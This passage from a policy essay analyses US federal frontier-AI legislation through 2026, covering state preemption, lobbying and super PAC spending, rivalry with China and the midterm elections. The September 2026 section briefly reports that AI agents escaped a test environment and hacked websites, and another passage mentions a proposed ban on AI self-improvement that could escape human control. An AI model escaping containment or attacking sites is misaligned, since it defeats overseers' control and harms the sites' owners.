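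On 19 November 2026, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update changed the federal rules from a ceiling to a floor, so states could keep stricter laws and pass new ones. The change answered the main complaint from her own side but gave up much of what had brought Obernolte into the partnership.

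### The case for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. They said protection should not depend on someone's zip code, and that developers needed one clear standard to invest. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, said the bill would prevent a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

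The argument about protection is sound, but a federal floor would protect people in every state just as well as a ceiling. Only the patchwork argument requires a ceiling, and for frontier models it was still weak in 2026. The California, New York and Illinois measures share most of their definitions and duties. A company that discovered the theft of its model weights could meet all three ordinary deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The patchwork argument would be stronger if states required incompatible tests, or if one state approved a model that another prohibited.

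Bullock's better argument for federal action was that states lack the staff and expertise to regulate frontier AI well. Illinois's bill would require audits, but it does not give an agency clear power to write detailed rules for the auditors, whom the companies would pay. California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's company xAI complied by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Either version of the Obernolte-Trahan bill would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards.

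He also thought that without a federal law, the executive branch would improvise. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argued that such decisions need a clear legal basis and a fair process for the company. States cannot provide either, which is a strong reason for Congress to legislate but not a reason to prevent states from asking for more disclosure.

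### The case against preempting too much

Many opponents of preemption also want a federal law. The Center for American Progress called for a strong federal floor that would ban the most dangerous uses of AI and leave states free to add protections. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

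Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a useful test, and the June draft failed it in at least two cases. California requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and requires large AI companies to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would preempt the first law and part of the second. The draft proposed reporting duties for frontier developers and voluntary standards for marking content, but neither would fully replace the state rules. Her office defended the change by noting that the training-data law also burdened start-ups and open-source developers. That is fair, but Congress could have exempted them and kept the rule for everyone else.

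The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing the test, because it would block state rules only on subjects it regulates itself. Bullock had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, mainly because of its broad preemption. He called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The July bill's preemption clause would take effect immediately, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. If the clause covers existing state laws, California could lose the power to enforce its own framework rule months before the federal one began. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would add little burden for developers, since the larger ones already have to comply with California's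 law.

A ceiling could also become outdated. Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would block stricter laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI became more capable and its dangers harder to deny. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a ceiling could keep the rules of 2026 in place and leave only Congress able to improve them. Given how little Congress had passed since 2023, this is the strongest objection to a permanent ceiling. The June draft's three-year limit partly addressed this objection, but the sponsors dropped the limit when they narrowed the clause.

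### Is preemption the price of a federal law?

By late 2026 it was common to assume that no federal AI bill could pass without preemption. The record supports a weaker claim.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI | Ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99-1 |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, with exceptions, in states that took certain broadband money | Five years | Collapsed within two days |
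| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | None | None | No committee vote |
| White House recommendation, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | Not specified | Advice to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on three frontier-safety subjects | No end date | In House committees as of September |
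| Thune-Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Not public | Not public | Under negotiation in mid-September |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | None that are stricter than the federal rules | None | Summary published, full text promised |

The claim is false for AI bills in general, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in 2025 without a clause overriding state laws on the same subject. Not every frontier bill includes preemption either. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill does not, though it has not reached a vote.

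Preemption is more plausible in a frontier bill that could pass. Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would accept it before Trahan agreed, according to Bullock. The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would also override state AI laws, Stan reported. Companies have more to gain from a federal law if it frees them from stricter state laws, and some were spending heavily on politics to get preemption.

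Republicans have had to make concessions too. They failed to pass preemption through the budget bill and the defense bill, when they offered no serious safety rules in return. They found Democratic partners only after they accepted binding duties for frontier developers. The proposed preemption also narrowed in 14 months from most state AI laws to three subjects.

The Democratic victory in November strengthens supporters of a floor, but Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Hawley might provide one, since he opposed the 2025 moratorium and his own bill leaves state laws alone. The larger obstacle is Trump, who can veto a bill until January 2029 and has repeatedly demanded a single federal standard. Unless he changes his mind or Congress overrides him, a frontier-AI statute will probably have to include some preemption, though it could be as narrow as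 the clause in the July bill.

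## Lobbying, public concern and competition with China

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI at least some of the time in 2025, the year the Senate voted on preemption. Tanglis and O'Grady concluded that this lobbying had "effectively throttled" federal rules on AI. Two other factors could also explain why Congress passed no frontier-AI statute. Competition with China gave members a patriotic reason not to burden American companies, and the public may have worried about AI without punishing its representatives for inaction.

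### The growth of AI lobbying

Lobbyists must publicly report the issues they work on, so outsiders can count how many work on AI. *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (Tech Edition, 2025) cites a figure of 648 for 2024 from the research group OpenSecrets. Public Citizen counted individual lobbyists rather than organizations, and its search also covered data centers and autonomous vehicles.

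| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI | Individual lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | No comparable count | 3,570 | 26% |

AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, which suggests that attention from Congress drew in lobbyists rather than the reverse. Lobbyists could still have helped to stop bills afterwards. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups hired 82 percent of the lobbyists working on AI issues. The Chamber of Commerce had 91, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

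However, most of these lobbyists had little reason to care about frontier AI. Software and services companies hired just under 30 percent of the lobbyists working for corporations, and the other clients included Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. A frontier-AI statute would bind only a handful of developers, whereas a hospital or a bank had much more at stake in the 2024 Thune-Klobuchar bill, which would have regulated AI in health care and lending.

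Spending on AI lobbying is harder to measure because companies report one total for all their lobbying. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. That total covers work on many subjects. The totals for companies that do little besides AI are more informative. Citing the *Financial Times*, digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, to $3.53 million. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

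In 2024 some lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of movement on AI regulation to the industry's campaign, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, though lobbyists have an interest in believing this. Bills could also fail with the industry's support. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which never reached a Senate vote, and much of the industry wanted the moratorium on state laws that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. Blocking a bill is easier than passing one, so these defeats do not prove that the companies were weak opponents of regulation.

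### What research on influence can show

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study of how companies influence American AI policy. It defines regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions must hold, so if Congress fails to pass a good law because its committees cannot agree, that is not regulatory capture, even if companies benefit.

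In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, experts including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank leaders described which kinds of influence they thought mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting, which means steering officials toward some problems and solutions and away from others, in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings, came up in 13, and influence through academics in 10. Donations and gifts came up in only four, though the interviews took place before the large AI campaign funds existed.

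Agenda-setting plausibly describes part of what happened in the forums. Industry guests repeatedly asked for public research money, and the roadmap was much more definite about money than about safety rules. But many academics wanted the money too, so the companies may not have been the ones who persuaded the hosts.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to shut out competitors, the danger that Andrew Ng and Ted Cruz had emphasized. One of the three pointed out that billion-dollar training runs keep small rivals out even without regulation.

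Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, and they did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They collected informed opinions about companies' influence but did not measure its effect on any bill. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six public hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and looked for recurring stories about technology and government. She argues that participants used these stories to make some kinds of regulation seem unworkable or even anti-American. This kind of close reading can identify an argument but not how often people made it or whether it changed a vote. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly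 from the technology industry, but only five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings worked for companies. The other four were academics who wanted strict rules.

### The super PACs

In August 2025 the AI industry began preparing to spend heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded the first large one, Leading the Future. A rival network that supports stricter regulation, Public First, started a few months later. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

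Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the midterms. The center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, presents the money as one industry's effort to buy favorable policy. But its total includes money from Anthropic, which supports some binding rules, so it overstates how much was donated to oppose regulation.

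The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Manhattan congressional race of Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. A member of Congress could easily have concluded that sponsoring an AI safety law was politically dangerous, but Bores told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI and its data centers had become.

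Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by the AI groups lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which the AI groups copied, now inspire much less of the fear that gave them power in Congress. The cryptocurrency super PACs won nearly all the races where their candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

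The AI groups' losses are weaker evidence than Public First suggests, because Republicans did badly across the country for many other reasons. The money also came too late to explain the failures of 2023 and 2024. At most it made members more cautious in 2026, when several still introduced frontier-AI bills.

### Safety advocates' money and access

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", given who funds Public First. Anthropic also spent more on federal lobbying than OpenAI in the first half of 2026, though like any company it lobbies for its own interests as well as for safety rules.

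Safety advocates had good access to Congress from the start. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given heavily to AI safety research, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics accused the foundation of buying influence, as others accused the companies of doing. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the Senate in July 2023, and both attended the eighth forum, as did Malo Bourgon.

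They gained less from their access than their critics feared. The roadmap did not recommend the mandatory tests that all three had requested. They were also far outnumbered in Washington. Universities, unions and advocacy groups together accounted for 18 percent of the lobbyists hired for AI issues in 2025, and safety groups were only a small part of that share.

### From risk to rivalry

China was part of the debate from the beginning. Schumer mentioned foreign rivals in his 2023 framework and at the last two forums, but that year he usually presented safety as a way to sustain innovation.

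His emphasis changed in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivaled American ones at a much lower reported cost. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer took up the phrase "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957. He warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would "fall behind everywhere", and that China must not be the first to build artificial general intelligence. In about 300 words, he mentioned China five times but did not mention guardrails or any danger from the technology itself. He asked for legislation and investment so that the United States could "win".

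R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) describes the race with China as the dominant concern in Congress by then. The think tank, which favors light regulation, compares two hearings where Sam Altman testified, "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in May 2023 and "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025. Some of the change came from who chaired the hearings, since a Democrat led the privacy subcommittee that held the first and Cruz led the Commerce Committee, which held the second.

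Democrats had also adopted the language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee, telling the 2025 hearing that "we want to win against China". Leach's study ends in 2024 and does not count words, so it cannot show how large the shift was. A count of terms in hearings and floor speeches from 2023 to 2026 would show this.

Some researchers doubt that the US is in a race with China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the strongest version of this story comes almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to build general intelligence is among American companies. It adds that many people who promote the story stand to profit from it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which used competition with China to argue against copyright rules. Self-interested arguments can still be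 right, and DeepSeek had shown that Chinese companies could compete. But members of Congress needed to ask how much a particular rule would slow American developers.

The proposed rules differed greatly in how much they would have slowed American companies. The Romney bill's 90-day review could have delayed a release by months. Biden's Commerce Department planned to require reports that would have taken companies so little time that they could not have erased the US lead over China. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to requiring government approval before release but a poor objection to requiring disclosure.

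The same argument can support regulation. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to oversee exports of advanced chips so the United States can stay ahead, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). His bill would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with China, members of both parties insisted on American leadership but asked how to balance speed and safety (Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*).

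Rivalry with China gave members a respectable reason to oppose safety rules, especially from 2025, but it did not persuade them to provide the research money Schumer wanted. Federal spending on AI research stayed at around $3 billion a year, which suggests that fear of China was not the strongest force in Congress.

### Kingdon's window

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a more general account of why governments act on some problems and not others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy, he described three "streams" that develop mostly separately:

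- **Problems** are conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about, often after a crisis or a new measurement.
- **Policies** are the proposals that specialists develop, criticize and revise, sometimes for years. A proposal survives if it seems workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians.
- **Politics** covers elections, the national mood, pressure from organized groups and changes in who holds office.

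Major change becomes likely when the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. Someone, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, has to connect a ready proposal to the problem while politicians are willing to listen. Windows close quickly, because officials lose interest, another crisis arrives or the people in power change.

In 2023 ChatGPT and warnings from scientists drew attention to AI as a problem. The politics were fairly favorable, since the president and the Senate majority leader wanted to act and several Republicans were interested, although Republicans controlled the House. The main weakness was in the policy stream. Blumenthal and Hawley had an outline without legal definitions, the forum guests disagreed on basic questions, and the science of testing was immature. Schumer was well placed to be a policy entrepreneur but had no proposal to promote. The policy window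 had closed by the time Mitt Romney and his colleagues introduced a complete bill in December 2024.

This describes 2023 well, but the theory is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards, because a bill's passage can be taken to show that the streams came together and its failure to show that one was missing. The theory is more informative when a second case has a different combination of streams, as September 2026 did.

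### Downs's cycle

The economist Anthony Downs offered a gloomier theory in a 1972 essay on the environmental movement. He thought public attention to many problems went through five stages:

1. The problem exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event causes alarm, along with confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
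4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, bored or distracted by something new.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though programs created during the second stage may survive.

Downs's first three stages fit AI well. ChatGPT caused alarm, and Schumer promised comprehensive legislation within months. The drawbacks of legislation then became clearer, including the possible loss of America's lead and limits on open models. The AI Safety Institute, created during the alarm, survived under a new name, as Downs would have expected.

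But interest did not decline the way he described. Congress heard from only about a fifth fewer witnesses on AI in 2025 than in 2023, and the number of AI bills rose in 2024. The number of AI lobbyists, who tend to follow congressional attention, also kept increasing.

Public opinion does not fit the theory any better. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. Comparing only those two years does not show that the figure had already reached 52 percent in August 2023 and stayed close to that level afterward. But among adults under 35, concern kept growing, from 40 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026.

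Downs expected some problems to hold public attention longer than others. He thought interest in pollution would fade slowly because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, and they could blame a small group of wealthy companies for it. AI data centers have the same features. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed building one in their area, mostly because of its effects on the environment and their quality of life.

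Lasting public concern about AI still does not explain how a member of Congress will vote. A voter can dislike AI but choose a candidate because of inflation or abortion. Polls also rarely ask people to choose between particular bills, so a senator could respond to the same concern with a law on deepfakes, electricity prices or frontier models. For most of this period, members had little reason to think voters would punish them for failing to pass a law on frontier models.

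### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026 people inside AI companies again warned that the technology could be catastrophic, and this time Congress had several frontier-AI bills to consider. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said fears that AI would wipe out humanity were overstated, and that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium on AI development, saying the country would "lose our edge to China", although the main bills before Congress did not propose one.

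Senate leaders were less dismissive but no more encouraging. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, told Roll Call that he saw no solution close to a vote. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup, but he was unsure whether the parties would agree. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their weekly policy lunch. By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

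In Kingdon's terms, this was nearly the reverse of 2023. The problem was more vivid, since AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked websites, and the policy stream now contained detailed bills. But the politics were worse, because the president and the speaker opposed new rules and an election was weeks away. The comparison supports Kingdon's claim that alarm and a good proposal are not enough. It also counts against the idea that better-prepared senators could have passed a law in 2023 simply by writing one.

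The positions of a few leaders explain more about that month than lobbying or competition with China does. Companies had been lobbying for years, and some wanted a federal law. Johnson did cite competition with China, but Trump objected more broadly, denying that there was a problem for Congress to solve.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November. The election also gave members of Congress evidence that people who worried about AI would vote on it. In an NBC News exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also favored restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Hickok and Rotenberg.

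The exit poll is ambiguous evidence of support for a frontier-AI statute because its question combined AI with data centers. Someone worried about a higher electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone worried about a pandemic, and 76 percent of voters opposed a new data center in their own community. Candidates can promise lower electricity bills much more easily than they can explain model evaluations, so the election may help data-center legislation more than frontier-AI legislation.

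Schumer's aims have nevertheless broadened since the roadmap, when he rejected one large plan in favor of separate bills. In November 2026 his spokesperson told Giella that Senate Democrats had been working for months with their incoming committee chairs and intended to pass "comprehensive legislation" on AI's serious risks. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, wanted to go further by banning AI systems from improving themselves in ways that might let them escape human control and by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, the expert agency that Congress stopped funding in 1995.

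In 2023 Schumer had a willing president, but Republicans controlled the House and he had no finished bill. In January 2027 he will have bills, a Democratic House and voters who say they care, but the president has called the danger a hoax. The parties may also be further apart. Amy Klobuchar warned in July 2023 that the bipartisan mood might not last, and by September 2026 Pew was reporting that Democrats had become more worried about AI than Republicans.
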